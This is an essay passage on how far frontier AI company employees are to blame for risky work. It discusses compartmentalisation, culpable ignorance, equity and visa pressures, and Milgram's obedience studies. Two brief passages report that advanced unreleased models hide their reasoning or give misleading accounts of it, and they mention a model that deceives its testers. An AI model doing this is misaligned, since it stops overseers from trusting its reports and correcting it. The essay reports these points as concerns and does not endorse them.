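Frontier companies let their researchers argue quite openly about the danger, but they restrict technical details even among their own staff. In 2025 OpenAI was using a system called "information tenting", which limited employees to the projects they had clearance for. While the company was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, people working on the model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system isolated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed their work.

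The aim was to stop rivals from copying OpenAI's models, and there is no sign that the company wanted to keep its staff from learning about harm, but staff can still end up not knowing. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August, describes the facts AI companies protect most carefully. They include which earlier models a new one descends from, how well each model predicts text (measured by perplexity loss), and how fast that figure is improving. Those numbers would be very useful to an engineer who wanted to judge how quickly the danger was growing. OpenAI has since published its own, which Zarkesh calls "a true olive branch" to its competitors.

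Staff also have reason to be careful about sharing what they learn. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. She also describes elite researchers who criticise company strategy on X and keep their jobs. An employee may therefore be free to call the race reckless without being free to share the evidence with a colleague.

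Companies can also scatter knowledge by reorganising. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the report was accurate, the change could leave fewer people seeing all the evidence, though more people might see some of it.

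Compartmentalisation excuses an engineer for not acting on a test result from a project she had no access to. It is a weaker excuse for assuming that all was well. Most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge during the Second World War did not know they were helping to make an atomic bomb, but a pretraining engineer knows that she is making a more capable AI and that she hasn't been told everything. She can ask whether anybody independent of the release decision has all the relevant information, and she would learn something even from a refusal to answer.

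Some facts are hidden from everyone. Mills's sources said that the most advanced unreleased models show less of their reasoning than earlier ones did, and sometimes produce misleading accounts of it. If nobody at a company can tell whether its newest model is under control, it would be strange to count this as an excuse. The uncertainty is a reason for caution, just as a chemist who can't tell whether a mixture will explode has a reason not to heat it in a crowded room.

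### Distance from the harm

Even without deliberate secrecy, people in large organisations often don't know what their work leads to. In "Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy" (1992), David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argued that organisations divide up knowledge as they divide up labour. One employee may know what a component is for, another that it sometimes fails and a third where customers will install it. People are usually to blame only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing. If nobody knew all the relevant facts, there may be no one to blame for a serious wrong.

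The three philosophers argued that people who work in such an organisation take on duties that apply before anyone knows of a particular wrong, including duties to investigate and to pass on what they find. An employee who says "I only knew my part" may then be describing a failure to meet those duties rather than giving an excuse. This seems right for someone who had a reason to ask and a way of asking. Expecting it of everybody would be excessive, because a company where each person investigated everyone else's work would produce very little, including very little safety research.

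The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman tried to explain why people fail to ask what their work leads to. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), he argued that when many steps separate people from the final result, most of them never see what they have helped to do. His examples include workers in a factory that makes napalm, the burning jelly that American forces dropped in Vietnam. One worker mixes chemicals and another packs canisters, and with the work split up like this, few of them will think they have anything to do with a child burned by napalm. Bauman added that people in such jobs start to judge themselves by how well they do the task instead of asking what it is for.

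Bauman's account explains moral blindness well, but it doesn't excuse the person who has it. Anyone who defends herself by pointing to the chain of tasks between her work and the harm has evidently noticed that the two are connected.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found something similar when they interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for "Dislocated Accountabilities in the 'AI Supply Chain'" (2023). Developers usually assemble a system from modules that other people wrote, and others then build that system into a product. The engineers often thought that the questions in ethical guidelines, such as who might suffer from a system, were outside their responsibility or beyond their power to answer. They tended to think these questions belonged to people earlier or later in the chain.

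Modular work can make not knowing a reasonable excuse. Someone who publishes a general tool for labelling images can't foresee every use that strangers will find for it. The excuse is weaker at a frontier company, where one firm handles most of the process from pretraining to release. A pretraining engineer may have no idea which customers will misuse the model, but if she fears that the model itself will become uncontrollable, the danger comes from the model she is working on. Widder and Nafus did 27 interviews, so they can't show how common the attitude is, and they were not studying staff who hear about extinction from their chief executives.

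### When ignorance excuses

Most people accept that honest ignorance can excuse, as it does the nurse whose pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. In "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), the philosopher Gideon Rosen turned this ordinary thought into an argument with a startling conclusion:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. She is to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from some earlier failing for which she is to blame, such as skipping a check.
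3. If she didn't realise at the time that skipping the check was wrong, she acted from ignorance then too, and the same question arises again.
4. So blame has to start at a moment when she did wrong and knew that it was wrong.

Rosen applied this to ignorance about morality as well as about facts. His example was a slaveholder in the ancient Near East who had never met anyone who doubted that slavery was permissible. Rosen thought the man did terrible wrong but might not be to blame for it. Since we rarely know whether a person knowingly did wrong in the past, he concluded that we can rarely be confident in blaming anybody.

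On this view, the least blameworthy employee is the one who has never felt any need to think about risk. William FitzPatrick objected to this kind of result in 2008, using the example of Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely believes that his business methods are fair. FitzPatrick argued that Potter is still to blame, because he could reasonably have been expected to know better and only vices such as arrogance and laziness stopped him. This is more convincing than Rosen's conclusion. If someone never wonders whether her work might hurt other people, she can be criticised for her lack of interest in them, even if she never noticed it.

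AI staff may not escape blame even on Rosen's account. The slaveholder had nobody to tell him he was wrong, while an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic has colleagues, petitions and newspapers. She has probably thought at some point that she ought to look into the criticisms, and then didn't. If she knew that she was neglecting something she owed to others, her ignorance can be traced back to a knowing wrong, which is what Rosen requires for blame.

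Holly Smith examined that earlier moment in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). She describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He didn't know the treatment was dangerous, but he would have known if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal, as he should have. Smith called the failure to read it a "benighting act", meaning one that leaves a person ignorant later. She asked whether the doctor is to blame for the blinding or only for not reading the journal. A colleague who skipped the same issue but never had such a patient would have been just as careless. Smith found it surprisingly hard to justify blaming the first doctor more, since by the time he treated the baby he was doing what he believed was best.

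If Smith's doctors are equally careless, an engineer who passes up a good chance to learn what her model might do is already to blame for that, even if the model turns out to be harmless. How much she is to blame depends on how easily she could have found out and how much was at stake. Spending an hour reading a published report is a small effort for someone who trains the model it describes, but nobody would expect it of the office cook.

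### Wilful blindness and the unread report

The leading American statement of how the law treats people who arrange not to know something comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no infringement, and Pentalpha supplied the fryers to American sellers.

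SEB could win only if Pentalpha had known that the sales infringed a patent. The Supreme Court ruled for SEB by eight votes to one, borrowing from criminal law the rule that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness and negligence, which don't require a person to avoid the truth on purpose. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge.

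An engineer who never reads her company's risk reports because she hasn't got round to it, or because she assumes they contain nothing new, meets neither condition, though she may be negligent. If she strongly suspects that the latest report describes a model that deceives its testers, and leaves it unopened because she would then feel she had to do something, she meets the first condition. It is less clear whether she meets the second, because not reading is hardly a deliberate action in the way that misleading a lawyer is. She does take a deliberate step if she mutes the channel where colleagues discuss test results, or asks a friend on the safety team not to tell her.

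A court would be unlikely to hear her case, since her work is lawful. Morally, muting the channel seems little different from never opening it if her reason is the same. Her motive matters more. She is putting her own peace of mind ahead of information that bears on other people's safety.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated as low the risk of its covered models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Reading the report might have reassured an engineer who had avoided it out of dread. She would have been wrong about its contents but, like Smith's second doctor, she would have been lucky, and just as careless as if the report had confirmed her fears.

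If she read only the summary, she would also have missed how the company reached its conclusion. Part of its case was that the models were unlikely to have strong enough abilities to cause such a disaster. That is reassuring about the models covered, but a pretraining engineer's job is to make the next model more able, so the better she does her work, the less she can rely on that part of the report.

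### How often people choose not to know

Psychologists and economists have measured how readily people avoid unwelcome facts. In the standard experiment, which Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang devised in 2007, a participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. Her choice also determines whether a stranger gets $5 or $1, but she can't see which option is better for the stranger unless she clicks a button. Clicking is free, so she has every reason to do it unless she cares only about her own payoff.

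In "Ignorance by Choice" (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of 22 research articles with more than 6,500 participants. About 40 per cent of people chose not to find out how their decision would affect the other person. The share who acted generously was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters told them. So some people who would give up money for a stranger if they knew the facts prefer not to find out.

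Some of those who didn't click were presumably bored or in a hurry. But Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more generous than people who were given the information automatically. This suggests that people who look tend to be those who already mean to be kind, and that at least some of the others use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish.

The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars, and participants could get a definite answer by pressing a button, whereas a risk report is long and its conclusions are disputed. An engineer may also stand to lose her career and a fortune in shares, which should make avoiding the facts more tempting than it was for $1. The findings can't show what proportion of AI staff avoid such facts, but they make it reasonable to ask an engineer who says "I didn't know" whether she ever tried to find out. They also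 point to a simple remedy for companies, which is to show the results of safety tests to everyone who worked on the model.

### Reasoning towards a comfortable answer

People can also read all the evidence and still avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. In the letter he published that November, he wrote that he hadn't appreciated "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until he left.

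Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because the better their intentions look, the weaker its case for staying at the frontier becomes. Staff have the same incentive, which he thinks is strongest for people who took the job to do good. For them, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". His colleagues were clever and well-meaning and mostly shared his biases, which made the biases harder to see.

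Zarkesh's first-hand account supports Elmore's warning that employees gradually stop seeing the danger in their work. But in the three months after he left, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. These may have replaced his old biases with new ones, a common weakness of such testimony. Anthropic might also benefit from distrusting OpenAI and still be right to distrust it, since a motive for believing something doesn't make the belief false. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a good deal of credit, including for delaying a training run and moving many researchers to safety work.

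He wasn't wilfully blind under the test in *Global-Tech*, because he took no deliberate step to avoid a fact he suspected. But he may still be to blame for what he failed to see, since much of what changed his mind was available before he resigned. He could have talked to people at rival companies while he still worked at Anthropic, as other employees can now. Someone who knows that her income, her friendships and her good opinion of herself all depend on one answer has a reason to check it with people who don't have the same stake in it.

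### Not taking it in, or taking it in and carrying on

Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of not having absorbed the stakes and Anthropic's of having absorbed them and raced anyway. This oversimplifies the two workforces. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described the world as "locked in a deadly race" in a comment he added to *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's staff did sign it at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, which fits Coxon's contrast, but their chief executive had signed too, which may have made it easier. Still, his contrast raises a fair question about whether a person who understands the stakes and races anyway is more to blame than one who hasn't absorbed them.

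On the simplest view, staff who know about a danger are more to blame than those who don't. If two engineers do identical work and only one believes that it might kill a great many people, she is knowingly risking their lives, while the other is at worst careless. Courts generally punish recklessness more than negligence for the same reason.

But people who have "not internalised the stakes" usually still know what they are. A smoker can recite the statistics on lung cancer and light another cigarette. Similarly, an engineer who agrees over lunch that AI might end the world, but never thinks about it at her desk, isn't ignorant in any sense that Rosen or Smith would recognise. She has the belief but doesn't act on it, so she has less excuse than someone who honestly examined the arguments and found them weak, even though both may behave identically at work.

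A person who knows about the danger may also have a justification that a careless person lacks. Marks believes that extinction is possible, and he stays because he hopes his safety research will make it less likely. If that hope is well founded, he is justified in staying and less to blame than a colleague who never considered the danger. If he has talked himself into it, as Zarkesh describes, he is partly to blame for the poor reasoning, though he did give some thought to other people's safety. An engineer is in the worst position if she thinks the danger is serious, doesn't believe her work reduces it, and carries on because the problems are interesting and the pay is good.

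Once an employee has heard a credible warning about her own work, she has to answer either for what she knows or for not having tried to find out. So although learning more can make her easier to blame, she can't avoid blame by staying ignorant, and if she finds out, she might be able to do something about the problem.

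## How free are AI workers to refuse or leave?

An engineer who finds out that her work may be dangerous can refuse to do it or resign. If she does neither, she may say that she had no choice. She may mean that she was unable to leave, like a prisoner. She may mean that leaving would have seriously harmed her, for example by ending her right to live in the country. Or she may mean that she would have had to give up a gain, such as shares she would have received if she had stayed. American and British companies can't force their staff to keep working, so hardly anyone there is literally unable to leave. Serious harm and a missed gain are easier to confuse, because people can feel hurt by missing out on a fortune they never had.

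### What counts as having no choice

Courts define duress much more narrowly than most people do in conversation. English law and the International Criminal Court both require a threat of death or serious injury. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a man who had smuggled cocaine said that a criminal gang had threatened him and his family with violence, that he was deeply in debt, and that the gang might reveal his homosexuality. The Court of Appeal ruled that debt and fear of exposure could not excuse him on their own, but a jury could consider them together with the threat of violence. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, requires a threat of unlawful force. An engineer who feared only that she couldn't pay her mortgage would have no defence under any of these rules.

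We would blame a man less for keeping a harmful job if he needed its health insurance to pay for his daughter's medicine. But it matters whether he would lose something he has or miss out on something he hopes to get. In "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal would leave someone worse or better off than in the normal course of events. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat. A company that promises an engineer a million dollars to stay for three more years is making an offer, and she is as free to leave as she was before. If the work is wrong, the offer explains why she does it but doesn't excuse her, just as a bribe doesn't excuse the official who takes it.

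Facing a real loss doesn't always excuse someone for contributing to harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016) that people must give up more to avoid contributing to harm than to relieve suffering they had no part in. For example, most of us think a driver whose brakes fail must steer into a wall and wreck her car if she would otherwise hit a pedestrian, but not that she must sell the car to pay for a stranger's operation.

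How much an engineer should give up therefore depends on how much danger she thinks she adds. If she believes that her next year of work raises the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a billion, that amounts to eight deaths on average, since about eight billion people are alive. Few people would accept a bonus as an excuse for that. The figure is only a guess, and it could be close to zero if a colleague would otherwise do the same work. This reasoning also has strange results elsewhere, since almost anything might change the odds of extinction by one in a billion. But someone who takes the danger as seriously as some Anthropic staff do needs a better excuse for doing the work than money.

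### What a researcher loses by leaving

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. The average is a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher has, because at least 400 early employees hold $100 million or more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) adds that the average ignores tax and the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to turn their options into shares. More than a third of the total, about $85 billion, was in stock units that staff had not yet earned when trading began.

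An employee's shares vest, or become her own, as she completes months or years of service, and she normally forfeits any unvested shares when she leaves. Even vested shares are usually hard to sell while the company is private. After the company goes public, a lock-up stops insiders from selling for a time.

Take an invented mid-level researcher who joins with a grant of 24,000 shares. They vest evenly over four years, except that she gets nothing until she has stayed for six months, which is how long Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff have to wait. At the end of each year the company gives her another 6,000 shares, which also vest over four years. If she leaves just before one of these extra grants, and the shares are worth $83, her position before tax is:

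| | Leaves after one year | Leaves after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | 6,000 shares, worth $498,000 | 33,000 shares, worth $2,739,000 |
| Gives up | 18,000 shares, worth $1,494,000 | 9,000 shares, worth $747,000 |

If she leaves after one year, she gives up about $1.5 million, but that is pay for three years of work she hasn't done. After four years she has earned all of her first grant and can hardly say that leaving would ruin her. She would still give up $747,000, because the company keeps adding new shares, so she will never leave if she waits until leaving costs her nothing. She may also have taken on a large mortgage expecting those shares, which would make leaving a real hardship, though one she did much to cause.

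The lock-up gives her less reason to stay than one might expect. According to Fore, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company reported its 2026 results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) notes that former employees could also sell on the first day.

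But the lock-up does give her a reason to keep quiet. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that they had fallen to $88.30 by the end of the next day. The researcher's 6,000 vested shares would have lost about $139,000 in value in two days, while she could sell only a few of them. MarketWatch expects the company to release locked-up shares in stages over the following year. During that time, anyone who holds them has a financial reason not to frighten investors, even if she has left the company.

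Leaving a private company can be harder. An early employee with 100,000 options at Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91 would have to pay $291,000 to turn them into shares, and perhaps a large tax bill as well, before she could sell any. American companies often give departing employees only three months to do this. If she couldn't raise the money, she would lose options she had already earned, which is a much better excuse for staying than the loss of unvested shares. Once the company is listed, she can usually pay by selling some of the shares.

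### When OpenAI tied shares to silence

An employee who leaves can also lose vested shares if her contract lets the company take them back. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the share sales it organised, which were almost the only way to turn the equity into cash.

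Daniel Kokotajlo, who had done governance research at OpenAI, left that spring and refused to sign. He thought the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises, and it removed them from its exit papers.

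Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), which draws on New York Magazine's October 2026 interview with him. But when he refused to sign, he had no way of knowing that he would keep it.

OpenAI's clause was a threat in Nozick's sense, because the vested equity already belonged to the staff. It gives a fairly good excuse to someone who left before May 2024 and said nothing about what she had seen, especially if the equity was most of what she owned. It doesn't excuse the work she did there. The clause also made resigning less useful, since the public learns little from someone who leaves but can't explain why.

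Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts how a group of current and former staff publicly accused OpenAI in June 2024 of using such agreements to stop people from voicing concerns. OpenAI later said that former employees could take part in its share sales on the same terms as current ones. A California law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so it may not cover a pretraining engineer. It also protects reports to officials more clearly than posts on X. Still, by September 2026 Coxon could publicly criticise OpenAI while owning equity in it.

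### Should safety staff hold shares at all?

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader called Adam asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity. Adam thought that anyone helping shape Claude's character should make sure they would not lose a fortune if they concluded that a model was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee replied that he hardly ever thought about his shares when he argued for something that would cost the company money. He believed that his friends, his status and his secure job distorted his judgement far more. Another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him. If his account is right, though, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the bias.

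Another commenter suggested that owning shares could make an employee more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues would know that she too stood to lose money by recommending caution. However, he thought the public would trust a warning more if the speaker had no financial interest.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said it also affected other employees, and leaders most of all, since they have the most equity and the most influence. But he decided to accept the shares for the time being, because he wanted to be able to give money away and cared about his own security, his freedom to choose later work, and perhaps raising children. He said he might give up the equity later if his role or his view of the downsides changed.

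He also pointed out that if only safety staff were expected to refuse equity, which makes up much of their pay, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more powerful, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid this and seems the best of the options the two sides discussed. One Anthropic employee had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of his shares to charity, but this is a weaker remedy because a donor who cares about his causes still wants the shares to be worth as much as possible.

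The prospect of losing equity is a weaker excuse for staying if the employee knew when she accepted her shares that they might make it harder to leave.

### Staff on visas

Foreign workers who resign can also lose the right to stay in the country. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled work, and may work only for an employer that has petitioned for them. A holder who resigns or loses her job has up to 60 days, or until her authorised stay runs out if that is sooner, to find another sponsor, change to a different immigration status or leave the country.

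Sixty days may be plenty for an experienced AI researcher who is happy to join another technology company. A new employer can file a petition while she is still in her old job, and she can move as soon as it is filed. But if she is leaving because she thinks the whole industry is dangerous, she can't take six months off to think, or support herself by writing and campaigning, as a citizen might. She could perhaps join a non-profit willing to sponsor her. A green card, which would let her stay permanently, often depends on her current employer, and a new employer may have to repeat much of the application. People born in India can wait more than a decade for a green card.

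In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions, due to lapse after a year unless he extended it. That October the immigration service issued guidance that generally exempted people lawfully in the country who were extending their stay or changing employer, so the fee did not directly obstruct moves between companies. It mattered more to someone who resigned, ran out of time and went home, because an employer who wanted to bring her back might have to pay it. In December 2025 the government adopted a rule that favours better-paid jobs in the lottery for new H-1Bs, which should help applicants hired by AI companies.

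Government records list H-1B approvals by employer, but they don't show how many people at each frontier company currently depend on a visa. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China. These figures cover universities as well as companies, and many of the researchers will have become permanent residents or citizens since. The figures show that a large part of the workforce came from abroad, but not how many would have to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

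Depending on an employer for a visa is a better excuse for staying than having unvested shares. An engineer who quits might have to take her children, who have grown up in California, to a country they barely know. That is a serious hardship, though it isn't duress in law, because nobody is threatening her with violence. Her excuse weakens over time if she doesn't try to reduce her dependence on the company, for example by looking for a sponsor whose work she thinks is safe.

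### Contracts that keep people from rivals

Workers' freedom to leave also depends on where they may work next. California's courts have long refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor, and a law that took effect in 2024 extended this rule to contracts signed in other states. English courts enforce such clauses if they go no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, used non-competes of up to a year for some of its UK staff, often on full pay. That November, the British government opened a consultation on limiting or banning non-competes.

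A non-compete gives an engineer little excuse for staying if she thinks all the frontier companies are reckless, because it only stops her from joining another one. If her employer pays her while it lasts, leaving is easier for her than for most people. The clause is a greater obstacle for someone who wants to move from a careless company to a more careful one. She would have to spend up to a year away from a fast-moving field, and her knowledge would be out of date by the time she started the new job. The clause also protects the careless company, which might otherwise fear losing staff to a rival with a better safety record.

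### Refusing without resigning

An employee who can't afford to leave may be able to refuse a particular task. American employers can usually dismiss someone for refusing lawful work, though California law protects people who refuse to commit a crime. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court let Gordon Tameny sue the oil company Atlantic Richfield, which he said had fired him because he would not help to fix petrol prices. An engineer who declines to speed up a training run has no such protection because the work is legal, so she has to rely on her manager's goodwill or on being hard to replace.

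It can be hard to tell whether a company has punished someone for objecting. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, after she opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to CNN, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections, while she called the accusation "absolutely false". Whichever account is true, her colleagues might reasonably have become more careful about objecting.

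Widder and colleagues studied this problem in the wider software industry before the current AI race. For a paper published in 2023, they surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21, on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Some engineers had raised objections, refused tasks or left. Others held back because they needed the income or their right to stay in the country depended on the job. Widder and colleagues concluded that even fairly powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and that building engineers' collective power would help more than teaching them to recognise ethical problems.

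The people in that study had chosen to talk about ethics, and few of them had the pay or bargaining power of a researcher at a frontier company today. Money worries should therefore be a weaker excuse for frontier AI staff than for the engineers in the study. But high pay doesn't protect a visa holder's right to stay or give anyone more time. David Robinson, who wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 about leaving OpenAI, had overseen the safety reports for twelve of its model releases. According to 不懂经, he complained that he and his colleagues went from one release to the next with hardly any time to consider deeper changes.

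### Who leaves, and who hears about it

Several well-known people left AI companies within a few days in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in an essay for The New York Times because the company was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared OpenAI would use what people had confided about their health and relationships to manipulate them. Sharma left Anthropic the same week and planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also left, but they are weaker examples of refusal because they posted friendly farewells and Musk said a reorganisation had required xAI to part with some people.

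In October, New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind at various times. According to 不懂经, they had mostly known about the risks when they joined and had since lost trust in the companies' leaders. Some left because they feared losing control of the technology, and others because they objected to military work or thought they could do better research on unemployment elsewhere. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, then joined Anthropic, which he also left.

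Several of them described losses that weren't financial. After Kokotajlo resigned, a researcher told him that he was nobody now and asked who would protect him. People who leave lose colleagues, computing power and early knowledge of what the next model can do. Coxon said that staying had been a way of coping with powerlessness, because he could at least watch the next model being trained. These losses help to explain why people stay, but they are a weak excuse. The sense of control is mostly an illusion for someone who can't change what the company does, and belonging to an important project is one of the rewards of the work.

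Leaving did not always mean giving up a career in AI. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an organisation to audit AI companies from outside. His example weakens the claim that staff have nowhere else to go, although a former head of policy research can attract funding that a junior engineer can't.

The people who resign in public are unusual. Axios observes that earlier researchers who left over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Even Coxon still had his OpenAI equity. Someone with debts, a sick parent and a temporary visa is less likely to resign, and if she does, she may do it quietly to avoid putting off her next employer. The famous resignations therefore show only that well-paid researchers with savings can leave. We can likewise infer very little from the silence of an engineer who is waiting for a green card, but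 rather more from the silence of a colleague with several million dollars in vested shares.

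## What do obedience experiments show about excuses for employees?

An engineer with several million dollars in vested shares can afford to leave, but she may excuse staying by saying that her managers and colleagues expected her to carry on, and that almost anyone in her place would have done the same. The best-known evidence for this excuse comes from experiments on obedience that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962.

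### Milgram's experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Forty men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, salesmen and engineers, volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man met an actor posing as a second volunteer, and a rigged draw made the actor the "learner" and the real volunteer the "teacher". The teacher watched as the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

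The teacher then sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. He tested the learner on pairs of words and had to give him a shock for every wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time. The machine never actually shocked the learner. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

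Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men went to 450. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students for predictions, and on average they thought about one person in a hundred would go that far. Many of the men sweated, trembled or laughed uncontrollably as they carried on. They could have stopped and kept the $4.50 they were paid, and the experimenter had no way to punish them.

In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes two volunteers who worried about responsibility, only one of whom thought someone else could take it from him. That volunteer, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, protested that he was not going to kill the man and asked who would take responsibility if something happened to the man. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi went on to 450 volts. The other, a medical technician whom Milgram calls Gretchen Brandt, stopped at 210 volts. When the experimenter told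 her that she had no other choice, she replied that they were there of their own free will and that she didn't want to be responsible for any harm.

### Who carried on, and when

Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment. These are the ones that bear most closely on employees:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, shouting | 25 of 40 |
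| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher has to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 |

The version in which another person pressed the switch is the most like an office job. The volunteers only helped to run the test, and all but three carried on to the end. They said the man at the switch was responsible. In the standard version, volunteers pressed the switch themselves and tended to say the experimenter was responsible. Milgram wrote in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that a destructive organisation needs only a few callous people to do the violence, because everyone else can do supporting work and feel "doubly absolved". A recruiter or a data engineer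 at an AI company is in a similar supporting position. The result suggests that she will feel little strain even if the work is wrong, so her lack of discomfort is poor evidence that it is right.

People also obeyed less when the victim was closer. According to Scientific American, almost every teacher went to 450 volts in a pilot study where the learner gave no sign of distress. An engineer likewise gets no sign of distress from the people a future AI system might harm.

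When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, some volunteers told him they were raising the voltage while they repeatedly pressed the lowest switch. Milgram observed that they found this easier than openly refusing. Other volunteers obeyed fully but took comfort in the thought that they disapproved. An engineer who believes her company is reckless, but tells only her friends and does the work anyway, is much like these volunteers.

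Nothing Milgram tried weakened the experimenter's authority more than having two fellow teachers refuse to continue. Both were actors. One stopped at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter told the volunteer to carry on alone. Thirty-six of the 40 volunteers refused at some point. The actors had shown them that refusing was possible and that nothing much happened to people who did. Most of those who refused denied that the other two had made the difference.

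### How well the findings have held up

Nobody could ethically repeat the full experiment today. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Burger chose that point because about four-fifths of the people who passed it in Milgram's experiment had gone on to the end. In Burger's version 70 per cent were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent who did so in Milgram's. The difference could easily be due to chance.

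Burger also had an actor posing as a fellow teacher refuse at 90 volts, but 63 per cent of the volunteers were still ready to continue past 150. One objector made little difference, whereas Milgram's two had greatly reduced obedience. This may be because Burger's objector was alone, or because he stopped before the learner had asked to be released. Either way, Milgram's rebel experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that one engineer's public resignation will help colleagues to refuse.

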